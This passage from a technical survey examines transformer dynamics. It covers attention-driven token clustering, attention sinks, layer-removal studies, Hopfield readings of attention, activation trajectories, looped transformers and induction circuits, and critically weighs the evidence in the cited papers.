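If each of two tokens has attention weight 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other, the eigenvalues of A are 1 for the shared part and 0.5 for the difference. If H multiplies every vector by 0.5, each layer multiplies the shared part by 1.5 and the difference by 1.25. After 12 layers, the ratio of the difference to the shared part has fallen to 11 percent of its starting value. If H multiplies every vector by −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, and the ratio grows about 130-fold over the same 12 layers.

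Dovonon and colleagues prove that positive eigenvalues of H make all tokens approach the same direction, while eigenvalues in [−1, 0) preserve differences between them. Even then, the matrix of token states can approach rank one, as it does when tokens gather at two opposite points.

They then measured seven pretrained models. Four vision models trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth. A small one trained on CIFAR-100 became less smooth, and a version of BERT trained on a single graphics card alternated between the two. The table shows how much each type of block changed the cosine similarity between tokens.

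| Model | Normalization | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | +0.006 | +0.040 | −0.078 |
| ViT-S (ImageNet) | −0.057 | +0.129 | +0.258 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | −0.061 | +0.163 | +0.005 |
| DeiT-B (ImageNet) | −0.064 | +0.192 | −0.052 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet) | +0.002 | +0.072 | −0.058 |
| DeiT3-L (ImageNet) | −0.166 | +0.211 | +0.117 |
| Crammed BERT (text) | −0.274 | +0.263 | +0.111 |

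Attention made tokens more alike in all seven models, which is good evidence for the basic tendency the clustering theorems describe. The other blocks sometimes strengthened this effect and sometimes reversed it, and in the BERT model, normalization undid all of it. So a theory of attention alone can be right about attention and still mispredict the model's behavior. None of the seven is a causal language model, and the proof doesn't cover causal masks because it requires every attention weight to be positive.

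Dovonon and colleagues also tested their eigenvalue rule by training models with the eigenvalues of H restricted to between −1 and 0, to preserve differences, or to between 0 and 1, to increase smoothing. This worked on CIFAR-100, where attention lowered cosine similarity by 0.086 in the first version and raised it by 0.052 in the second. On ImageNet the effects were reversed, and similarity rose by 0.054 in the version meant to preserve differences and fell by 0.005 in the one meant to smooth. The text models also showed a larger rise in the version meant to preserve differences. Dovonon and colleagues suggest that normalization weights may be responsible, because normalization before attention reverses the effect of H when its trained weights are negative. Any prediction of smoothing from the weights would at least have to include these signs.

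### When one long vector looks like collapse

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measures the entropy of token states in six language models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B. This entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation in the states. Averaged over 7,500 school mathematics problems, it drops in the middle layers, a pattern the paper calls a compression valley. At the same layers, the first token's state vector becomes extremely long and many heads begin to attend to that token. In a given model, this happens at the same layer for every prompt.

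This looks like the predicted rank collapse but appears to have a different cause. The paper proves that one token state much longer than the others is enough to create a dominant direction. Dovonon and colleagues use a measure called effective rank, which is 100 for 100 token states of equal length at right angles to one another. If one of those states has length 1,000 and the rest have length 1, the effective rank falls to about 2, even though no two tokens have become any more alike.

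Such a measurement can therefore pass a fidelity test for the wrong reason. If the first token were dropped from the calculation, a valley caused by clustering would remain, while one caused by the length of that token's vector would mostly disappear. Cosine similarities are less affected because they ignore length and because one unusual token belongs to only a small fraction of all pairs.

### Why heads attend to the first token

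In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks on the first token protect a model from over-mixing, in which attention spreads information between tokens until their states are hard to tell apart.

Barbero and colleagues argue from a bound on how strongly a change in one token's input can affect another token's final state. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the results. If heads give 80 percent of their attention to the first token, 20 percent is left for the others. With a single head per layer and no skip connections, a path that passes between ordinary tokens three times then has a weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008. They predicted more sinks in deeper models and with longer contexts, because both have more paths.

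In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models have a higher share of attention heads that place, on average, more than 80 percent of their attention on the first token.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78 |

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and became common at longer ones, although the models reached similar losses. These results meet the test of new prediction better than most in this field. The prediction concerns only the context length used in training. For an already trained model, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the measured sinks tend to weaken as the input gets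 longer.

Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. Without the special marker that normally starts the text, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. In a small model trained with this marker always first, removing it reduced the share of heads with sinks from 91 percent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In a model trained without a fixed marker, the sink formed at whichever token came first, and the loss was about the same with or without a marker.

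The rise in loss shows that the model depends on the marker, but over-mixing may not be the reason. A model that has never seen a text without its marker could fail in many ways when the marker is removed. Removing another token that appears just as regularly in training would have been a useful control. The experiment with "greatest" and "best" is more specific because it measures the spread of information directly.

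Attention sinks on the first token do not by themselves confirm the theorem that, under a causal mask and an identity OV matrix, all tokens converge to the position of the first one. How far a token moves depends on the value vector it receives as well as on the attention weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges* finds that the first token has unusually small keys and values, even though its hidden state has a large norm. The token attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. When its value is near zero, even an attention weight of 0.9 hardly moves the receiving token. Such a sink slows clustering, while in the theorem the first token draws the others toward it.

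The main rival explanation is that a head sometimes has nothing useful to add. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head can avoid changing a token only by attending to something with a negligible value. This is called the no-op account, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks must form in tasks where a model responds to a trigger and otherwise leaves its output at a default. Attention based on ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero, doesn't need a sink because its weights don't have to sum to one. In the paper's deeper models, some heads developed clear sinks and others did not. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a sink exists somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, credits the no-op account with explaining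 both the small values and the attention that models give to punctuation and image backgrounds, but notes that it explains little about how sinks develop during training.

Barbero and colleagues found a clear case of a head acting as a no-op in Gemma 7B. The head, in the first layer, attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-sequence marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker the smallest. They treat this as part of their own explanation, that sinks limit mixing, because a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. The growth of sinks with model size is therefore weak evidence for either account over the other, since a larger model may simply have more specialized heads that are idle most of the time. To separate the accounts, one could give every head a gate that can set its output to zero,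 then train at several context lengths. If limiting the spread of information matters in itself, the gates should close more often at longer lengths.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinks can have another function. In vision transformers, some sinks have tiny values and act as no-ops. Others have values of normal size and add nearly the same vector to every token, which the paper calls broadcasting. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, the no-op sinks are mostly in the early and middle layers and the broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones.

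To check this interpretation, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks' values in pretrained models. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero made little difference to the final image representations, but giving it the value of an ordinary token was disruptive. Removing the contribution of broadcasting sinks had a clear effect. As a control, they also set the value of a non-sink token to zero. The experiment meets the intervention test and distinguishes two kinds of sink that look like the same vertical stripe in an attention map. However, it supports an account of what particular heads do and does not depend on any theorem about clustering.

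Broadcasting also complicates the measurement of collapse. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but raises their cosine similarity if the vector is long enough. This could account for some of the smoothing researchers have measured in vision models.

### Removing layers from the middle

The three-phase theory of Isobe and colleagues predicts early clustering, a long plateau and a possible escape near the output. They cite layer-removal studies and reports of sudden changes in the last layers of multilingual models as possible counterparts.

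Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers whose output resembles their input. They measured the angle between the last token's state before and after each possible block, removed the block with the smallest angle, and usually repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed nearly level and then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and about 20 percent in the Qwen models.

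In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from language models or swapped neighboring ones without fine-tuning. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

These findings fit the idea of a quiet stretch inside the network, but several details don't match the theorem:

- Gromov and colleagues found that the most removable layers are deep ones, except the very last. The theorem predicts a plateau that starts soon after the input.
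- In the theorem, the phases at the two ends keep the same width however deep the network is. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and Llama-2 70B has 80. If both can lose about half, the smaller model needs roughly 16 and the larger one roughly 40.
- With the best possible weights, the feed-forward blocks in the plateau do almost nothing. But removing any layers from Llama-2 70B immediately hurt its results on grade-school mathematics and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

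Comparing layer counts assumes that a layer does the same amount of work in both models. If each layer of the larger model does less, the ends could span more layers and still fit the theorem.

More fundamentally, Gromov and colleagues compared one token with itself at different layers, whereas the theory concerns different tokens at the same layer. If tokens stopped moving while at right angles to one another, the test would find a plateau without any clustering. In unmodified GPT-2, Pham and colleagues found that distances between tokens rose in the early layers, where the theory predicts they should fall. The token vectors also grew longer, so a test based on angles might give a different result. The compression valley, where entropy is low in the middle layers, looks more promising, but the length of the first token's vector can produce it.

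A simpler explanation for why deep layers can be removed is that the residual stream grows. A layer that adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current state turns a state of length 4 by 14 degrees, but a state of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. Later layers can therefore look nearly redundant even if they compute as much as earlier ones. Gromov and colleagues similarly treat the final state as a sum of contributions from all layers. They argue that removing a layer with a small contribution should do little harm, especially near the end, where fewer later layers depend on it.

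Small steps would also explain why swapping neighboring layers does little damage. If each layer changes the state by about 10 percent, reversing two layers typically changes the result by only about 1 percent, because their order matters only through the effect of one small change on the other. This supports reading depth as time, with neighboring layers making small, similar changes, but it does not require the tokens to cluster.

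Lad and colleagues propose an explanation based on what the layers do, drawing on experiments with eight models. They suggest that the first layers combine tokens into larger units and the next ones build up features of the text. Later layers form predictions, and the last layer sharpens them by removing features no longer needed. On this account, the middle is robust because many layers refine the same features, and the last layer matters because it does something different. The three-phase theory also predicts that the ends are fragile, so removing layers is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Measuring the angles between tokens and the size of the feed-forward updates at each layer would be more informative.

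### Do heads retrieve patterns?

Tests of the Hopfield account examine single heads, which avoids the problem of weights changing across layers. Ramsauer and colleagues classified BERT's heads by how many tokens receive most of the attention. They found that heads in the first layers mostly average over nearly all tokens, while heads in higher layers average over smaller groups. They matched the broad attention to the global-average fixed point of their energy function and the narrower attention to fixed points called metastable states.

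The classification accurately describes attention weights, but one could get it by counting entries in an attention map. The count can also suggest the wrong fixed point. In the earlier example with two stored patterns, a head with β = 3 averages over both, although repeated updates would end close to just one.

Attention sinks also make retrieval harder to measure. A head that gives over 80 percent of its attention to the first token would count as retrieving a single pattern, and 78 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B do this. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, these heads retrieve almost nothing. The Hopfield energy depends only on queries and keys, so it cannot distinguish such a head from one that copies a useful word. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does one or the other, depending on the input, and the difference lies entirely in the values.

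There is also a reason to doubt that full retrieval is what a head should aim for. Suppose a cue ξ is one of several stored patterns x_i plus random Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry, and the patterns are equally long and equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cue came from x_i is proportional to exp(−|ξ − x_i|²/2σ²). Expanding the square and dropping the terms that are the same for every pattern leaves exp(x_i · ξ/σ²). The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the patterns, weighted by these probabilities:

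X softmax(Xᵀξ/σ²).

This is exactly one Hopfield update with β = 1/σ². For the two-pattern example with σ² = 1/3, one step gives (0.65, 0.35) and an expected squared error of 0.46. Continuing to the fixed point at (0.93, 0.07) raises the error to 0.62, because the fixed point weights a likely pattern as if it were nearly certain.

On a task like this, the best output is the one from a head that stops between two patterns, and a head that retrieves a single pattern gives that pattern too much weight. The energy function still gives the direction of the step and the right β for a known amount of noise. To test this in a trained model, researchers could add noise of increasing variance σ² to the training inputs and check whether the learned β falls in proportion to 1/σ². That would be a new prediction about the weights, which an attention map from a single model could not supply. In a language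 model trained on ordinary text, the stored patterns and the amount of noise separating a query from them are much harder to identify.

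## Measurements: reading a model from the path of its activations through the layers

The measurements so far test whether trained models obey an equation for attention. Researchers can also work without an equation, by recording a token's state after every layer, treating the sequence of states as a path, and looking for regularities in its shape. Neuroscientists study populations of neurons in a similar way.

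The basic quantities come from mechanics. The step Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l is the change that layer l+1 makes to h_l, the state after layer l. Speed is the length of a step, acceleration is the change in speed from one step to the next, and curvature measures how sharply the path turns, for example by the angle between successive steps. A state that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 2) has speeds of 1 and 2, an acceleration of 1 and a turn of 90 degrees.

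### A path through Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They took a reading before each attention and feed-forward block, giving 64 points per path. Most of the state's 4,096 entries changed little between neighboring points, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The state's speed rose most in the last third of the model, while successive states pointed in increasingly similar directions.

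The residual stream accounts for much of this. Each block adds to the existing state, so neighboring states resemble each other whatever the model has learned. The states also grow with depth, so a step can be longer than the one before it and still change the state's direction less.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each entry's value against its rate of change. The curves made an average of 10.7 turns over the 64 points, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers, and they liken the curves to unstable periodic orbits. But any value that repeatedly rises and falls will loop in the same direction on this kind of plot, because the point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Even a random walk does this, so a random walk with steps of realistic size would be a better control than shuffled layers.

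The most interesting experiment moved the state to a different point at a chosen layer and tracked it over the next 12 readings. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return toward the original path, while those displaced at layer 0 or 31 often ended up far from it. The abstract attributes this attractor-like behavior to the lower layers, but in these results it appears mainly in the middle ones.

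Fernando and Guitchounts did intervene on the model's state, but they judged recovery by its path in a two-dimensional projection and didn't report whether the model's next-word prediction also recovered. They used a single prompt and moved the state to points on a flat plane, where the model's actual states may rarely fall. They didn't compare any of their measures with a linear probe.

### How small changes travel through the layers

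A path shows where a state went, but not how it would have moved if it had started slightly differently. To measure this sensitivity, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They also analyzed OLMo before training, which let them separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

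About 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex, meaning that layers rotate states as well as stretch them. A random matrix of the same size, with independent normal entries, has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99 percent of its eigenvalues are complex too. The high share alone is therefore not evidence of anything specific to language models.

A layer that follows the gradient of an energy function, under the ordinary metric, has a symmetric Jacobian. Llama's early layers are far from symmetric, and its late layers are much closer. But without the skip connection's contribution, the Jacobian is far from symmetric at every depth. The late layers look more symmetric mainly because they change the state relatively little. The asymmetry is evidence against a simple energy function for trained layers.

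Multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 layers shows how a small change at the input affects the final state. The product for Llama had an effective rank of 6.7, and the paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterward, so training concentrated the model's sensitivity in fewer directions.

"Survive" is too strong a word, because effective rank measures how unevenly a matrix amplifies different directions. If a model amplified seven directions 100-fold and left the rest at their original size, its effective rank would be about 12, even though nothing had been lost and a later layer could still read the smaller components.

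The researchers then removed the part of each Jacobian that lets one direction feed into another, but kept its eigenvalues. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. This identifies the mathematical source of the bottleneck, but because they changed only these matrices, not the running model, it doesn't show how the bottleneck affects the model's answers.

### Can motion reveal a correct answer?

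Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to use the path to tell whether an answer is right. They gave language models a question with a possible answer and recorded the states of all the tokens. They first tested simple rules based on speed, acceleration, curvature and total path length.

Speed worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, and on some benchmarks it picked correct answers more often than the model's own probabilities did. No measure did this consistently across the four benchmarks, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to look for the best rules. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

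They then trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the steps Δ_l for every token and layer. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the last token's state in the middle layer. Each was trained on one set of questions and tested on others. The table gives the average accuracy on those other sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The two ARC sets and OpenBookQA contain science questions.

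| Training questions | Linear probe | LSTM on steps | LSTM on full states | Steps without their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The LSTM on steps beat the probe for all eight training sets that Damirchi and colleagues tried, by 0.8 to 11.7 points, and it also beat the probe with Qwen2.5-14B. Choosing the best layer for the probe would have closed little of the gap in the three cases above.

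But the LSTM reads every token at every layer, while the probe reads only one token at one layer. The fairest comparison is with the same LSTM reading full states instead of steps. The full-state version did better than the step version after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and much worse after OpenBookQA. So much of the advantage over the probe comes from reading more of the model with a more flexible tool, rather than from motion specifically.

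Steps also contain information about position, because the sum of the steps up to a given layer equals the state at that layer minus the starting state. An LSTM could in principle learn to compute this sum, so switching from states to steps mainly removes the starting state. This may help on OpenBookQA, where each prompt includes a statement of fact that the other datasets lack.

Ignoring the order of the steps also lowered scores. A reader that averaged over the steps did 3.6 to 6.1 points worse, but it also had no information about which layer each step came from. Labeling each step with its layer would show whether the sequence itself matters or only the depth at which each change occurs.

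Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their LSTM learns remain implicit. A second network that detects correct answers can be useful, but someone still has to interpret it. Damirchi and colleagues leave interventions to future work and suggest using the detector's score to find the heads and feed-forward blocks responsible for an error.

### The same step from different places

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) argues that motion alone leaves out too much, because the same step can mean different things depending on where it starts. One demonstration keeps a statement fixed and changes the text before it. Contexts that support the statement put the model in a different region of its state space from contexts that contradict it, and a method that uses only the steps does not record this difference directly.

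The paper gives the LSTM on steps two added descriptions of location, deliberately limited to keep it from relying on the answer's wording. One assigns the answer's final state to one of 128 regions. The other records the directions of the answer's token states in six middle layers but discards their lengths. On ARC-Challenge, a separate test recovered little of the wording from either the steps or the state a probe uses, but it recovered more from the state.

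The detector has to rank the correct answer above every alternative. This time the probe used whichever layer worked best on validation questions. The table gives average accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training questions | Linear probe | Motion only | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
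| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Motion beat the probe with five of the six training sets but did slightly worse with ARC-Challenge. The probe's lead was larger on new questions from ARC-Challenge itself, at 69.0 to 62.2. Adding location helped in every row, and in four of the six it helped more than switching from the probe to motion. The exceptions are CommonsenseQA, where switching to motion added 7.6 points and location added another 7.0, and HellaSwag, where the gains were 12.6 and 8.5.

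The paper's ablation starts with motion and adds location, so it doesn't show how well location would do alone. In one run, adding the directions from the six middle layers raised HellaSwag accuracy from 61.3 to 81.7 percent, and adding the regions as well brought no further gain. Reading locations from six middle layers also worked better on reasoning questions than reading them from all 32. A static reader with access to a few well-chosen layers might therefore match much of the result.

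The detector also transferred to factual questions, where it beat both the probe and the motion reader on four benchmarks. But on three of the four, choosing the answer to which Llama gave the highest probability scored 5 to 14 points higher, and this requires no training or access to activations. As in the earlier study, the researchers left the model unchanged, so they found a signal that accompanies correct answers but didn't test whether the model uses it.

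### One linear rule for many layers

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) looked for a simple rule that generates the path of activations, instead of training a network to read it. The Koopman approach replaces a complicated system with a linear rule that advances measurements of it one step at a time. A Koopman mode is a pattern in those measurements that the rule multiplies by a single number at each step, so it grows, shrinks or oscillates without changing its form.

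Kayal and Dashti used the entries of the token states as their measurements. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, they took 100 questions and fitted one matrix to predict each layer's state from the previous layer's. This matrix describes the average change across all the questions and layers, whereas a Jacobian describes one layer near one state.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix explained about 99 percent of the variation at most interior layers, though much less at the first few layers and the last one. Most of this apparent accuracy comes from the residual stream, which keeps neighboring states similar. On five subjects, predicting no change at all gave an average error of 24.5 percent of the state's length. By the measure that Kayal and Dashti use, a prediction with that error already explains about 94 percent of the variation. The matrix lowered the error to 19.0 percent, so it does capture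 part of the change between layers.

They then used the 50 strongest modes as a fingerprint of each subject. For 72 percent of subjects, the most similar fingerprint came from a subject in the same broad category, such as science or humanities, compared with 24 percent by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of a subject's questions matched each other 97 percent of the time. Six other Qwen and Llama models gave similar results.

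Machine learning was among the closest neighbors of econometrics, computer security and college computer science. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply the same quantitative computation to these subjects. Shared vocabulary could also explain their closeness, since a model that represents similar words similarly would put the subjects near each other even if the layers did nothing distinctive.

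One of Kayal and Dashti's own results supports the simpler explanation, that the topic information may lie in where the states are and not in how they move. Using all 100 modes gave almost exactly the same scores as using 50. With all 100, the fingerprint is just the full set of states that the fitted matrix can produce, regardless of which directions grow, shrink or rotate. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with static ones, such as the average state for each subject, or intervene on the modes.

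### Models that repeat one block

The concept of an attractor is hard to apply to ordinary transformers because each layer follows a different rule. Looped transformers avoid this problem by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, often to do more computation without adding parameters. Researchers can therefore look for a fixed point, a state that the whole block returns unchanged, and test whether nearby states approach it.

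In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 repetitions on grade-school mathematics problems. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro's kept drifting.

The layers inside the block keep working after the model reaches a fixed point. In a four-layer block, for example, each layer can move the state to a different place, provided the fourth returns it to where the first began. The state then follows the same cycle on every repetition, and each layer's attention pattern stays almost constant from one repetition to the next. In most of these models, one repetition went through roughly the same stages as an entire ordinary transformer, such as mixing information between tokens and then refining the prediction.

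Tokens can also reach a fixed point without gathering in one place, because each can settle at its own point. This applies especially to models that feed the original text back into the block on each repetition, a step the clustering theorems leave out. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of repetitions, and that the number is only weakly related to a token's position in the text.

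It is less clear what the model does on the way to a fixed point. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a review of looped models, reports mixed evidence that these models carry out a hidden chain of reasoning.

### Predicting which loops settle

Much of the theory of stability concerns the Jacobian at the fixed point. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if the Jacobian's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, the influence of the starting state shrinks exponentially. With a spectral radius of 0.9, a typical small difference between starting states falls to about half a percent of its original size after 50 repetitions. If the model received the text only at the start, the text's influence would gradually fade too, which is one reason to supply it again at each repetition.

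Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of stability by training small versions of Parcae that multiply the old state by a chosen number ρ before adding new information. If every repetition adds 1 to some component, that component levels off at 1.33 with ρ = 0.25, but reaches 128 after 128 repetitions with ρ = 1. The models were trained with at most 16 repetitions. When run for more, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept a steady perplexity and repeated the same stages, while with ρ = 1 the states kept growing, the stages drifted and perplexity rose.

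This is a controlled intervention, and the direction of the result follows from the theory. But it changes how the model is trained, and it predicts when a model will break down rather than what the model computes. Running the models for longer and measuring perplexity would also reveal the breakdown, but would not explain it.

The number ρ covers only the linear part of the update, and the rest of the block can change the outcome. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that some randomly initialized blocks circulate indefinitely. A standard theorem guarantees that a simpler system with eight variables converges when a strength parameter is below 0.117, but the system settles at values up to 0.25 and wanders from 0.30 upward. General guarantees can therefore be much too cautious, and how a particular model behaves depends on its Jacobian near the states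 it reaches.

### Equal accuracy, different dynamics

In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained very small looped transformers to decide whether a number was positive or negative. Fifteen networks with the same architecture all reached perfect accuracy, but they made the decision in different ways, depending largely on their random starting weights.

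In some networks, stronger evidence makes the fixed point for the wrong decision disappear. A state that starts there then moves to the right decision, but slowly at first, because the block still changes it very little near the place where the fixed point used to be. Kim describes this movement with a single variable:

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + b u(t)².

Here ε is the amount by which the evidence exceeds the level at which the fixed point disappears, and g and b come from derivatives of the trained network. Treating the repetitions as continuous time gives a passage time of

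τ = π/(2√(gbε)).

A problem with a quarter of another's excess evidence should take twice as long. Kim calculated the time scale for seven networks without fitting anything to their measured times. The ratio of measured to predicted time averaged 1.006, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The theory also predicted that 1 percent of a large set of problems would remain unsolved after a certain number of repetitions, and the measured share was between 0.7 and 1.1 percent.

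In another network, the wrong fixed point remains but becomes unstable, and the state circles around it before escaping. The formula does not apply there. We could not have found this difference from accuracy alone, so the dynamical description clearly adds information here. But these networks have states with only 16 to 20 entries and receive one input token, so we can learn little from them about attention in a long text.

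### Removing an oscillation

The best intervention so far comes from Park and Rusch (2026). *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* studies two looped reasoning models, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Both models' states oscillate as they settle near a solution, flipping from side to side in FPRM and spiraling in HRM.

Park and Rusch suspected that the oscillation was slowing down the rest of the state. Near a fixed point, they divide the distance still to travel into an oscillating part u and a remainder e, which approximately follow

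u(t+1) = S u(t) and e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t).

S describes how the oscillation changes on its own, A describes how the remainder changes on its own, and B describes how the oscillation disturbs the remainder. Suppose S = −0.9, so the oscillation flips sign and shrinks by 10 percent each step, while A shrinks the remainder by 30 percent per step. Without the oscillation, the remainder would fall to 1 percent of its size in about 13 steps. If the oscillation keeps disturbing it, the remainder eventually shrinks by only 10 percent per step, and at that rate the same reduction takes about 44 steps.

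To test this, Park and Rusch waited until a model was close to its solution, then halved or removed the oscillating part of the state once and let the unmodified model continue. They predicted the effect from the Jacobian at the solution, without fitting anything to the later steps. The changes in the rest of the state and the number of steps saved closely matched the predictions in both models. They report that removing the oscillation in FPRM left the decoded answer unchanged.

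This meets the tests of new prediction and intervention more convincingly than any measurement on an ordinary transformer described so far. A linear probe could show that the state contains the answer, but not how many fewer steps the model would need if someone removed one part of its motion. However, the theory predicts only how quickly the model settles on an answer it has nearly reached, not which answer that will be.

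Park and Rusch also tried suppressing the oscillation in FPRM throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilized. This made the model worse at its task, so oscillation seems to help early in the run, even though it wastes time near the end. The linear equations don't explain how it helps, because they hold only near the solution.

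## Comparison: what the dynamical views predict and miss about learned circuits

Park and Rusch's theory does not predict which answer a model will reach. Circuit researchers start from the answer and look for the parts of the model that produce it. The induction head is the best-understood circuit, so it offers the clearest comparison between the two approaches.

### An induction circuit on four tokens

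Suppose a model reads A B C A and has to predict B, the token that followed A the first time. Suppose also that a marker S comes before the text, as in many language models. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model with two attention layers and one head per layer can predict B.

1. Each token's state starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. The state of B is B + p₂.
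2. The first layer's head matches positions, so each token attends to the one before it. The head's OV matrix, Φ, copies A into B's state, which becomes B + p₂ + ΦA. The new term is a mark that means "preceded by A". In the same way, C receives the mark ΦB and the last A receives ΦC.
3. The second layer's head compares a token's own identity with the marks on earlier tokens. The last A looks for ΦA and finds it only on B.
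4. The second head copies B into the state of the last A, and the model's final matrix turns the copy into a high score for B.

If the match scores 1, everything else scores 0, and β is 8, the last A gives B 99.9 percent of its attention. C has no earlier occurrence to match. Elhage and colleagues found that in such cases induction heads attend to the start marker, whose value vector is so small that the heads add almost nothing.

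We can run the sphere model with identity weights on the same four tokens, without the marker, starting with A, B and C at right angles to one another. The two A's start at the same point because the model has no position vectors. At β = 1, the last A gives 37 percent of its attention to itself, 37 percent to the first A, and 13 percent each to B and C. The two A's already coincide, so the attention between them moves neither. B and C pull the last A equally, and by symmetry it stays equally close to both until all the tokens meet. Position vectors that set the two A's slightly apart would add a pull toward the first A, but they would add nothing that singles out the token after it.

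Different weights would not solve the problem. Geshkovski and colleagues note that shuffling this model's input only shuffles its output. Swapping B and C gives the text A C B A, for which the correct prediction is C. The last token stays in place, so its final state is the same as before. The model must therefore make the same prediction for both texts, and at least one prediction is wrong. Extra heads and feed-forward blocks would not help either, because the argument relies only on the model having no position vectors and no causal mask.

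A causal mask supplies some information about order, because each token attends to a different set of earlier tokens. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, prove that three layers can implement induction without position encoding. But with identity weights, the mask draws every token toward the first one, whatever the text.

### What the consensus model leaves out

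Besides token order, the circuit needs two heads with different jobs, one that matches positions and one that matches a token with a mark. Identity weights, however, apply the same rule everywhere. Both heads could be in a single layer if it ran twice, writing the marks on the first pass and using them on the second. A model that shares weights across layers, such as ALBERT, could therefore still form the circuit.

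The second head finds B only because its keys include what the first head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. They measure it by multiplying the second head's QK matrix by the first head's OV matrix, then dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The result is zero if the second head's keys don't depend on the directions in which the first head writes. Energy functions and similarity histograms describe a collection of tokens, so two models could have the same histogram but different connections between their heads.

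Information that a head copies to a token also needs its own directions in the residual stream. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes a trained two-layer model and finds that it uses four separate subspaces. One holds the original token and position vectors, and another holds what the first head copies. The second head writes its copies of the original vectors to a third subspace and its copies of the first head's output to a fourth. The model can therefore store "this token is B" and "A came before it" separately. With an identity OV matrix, B's vector moves toward A's instead. From the resulting intermediate vector, a later layer could not determine whether A came just before B or much earlier, or whether B resembled A from the start.

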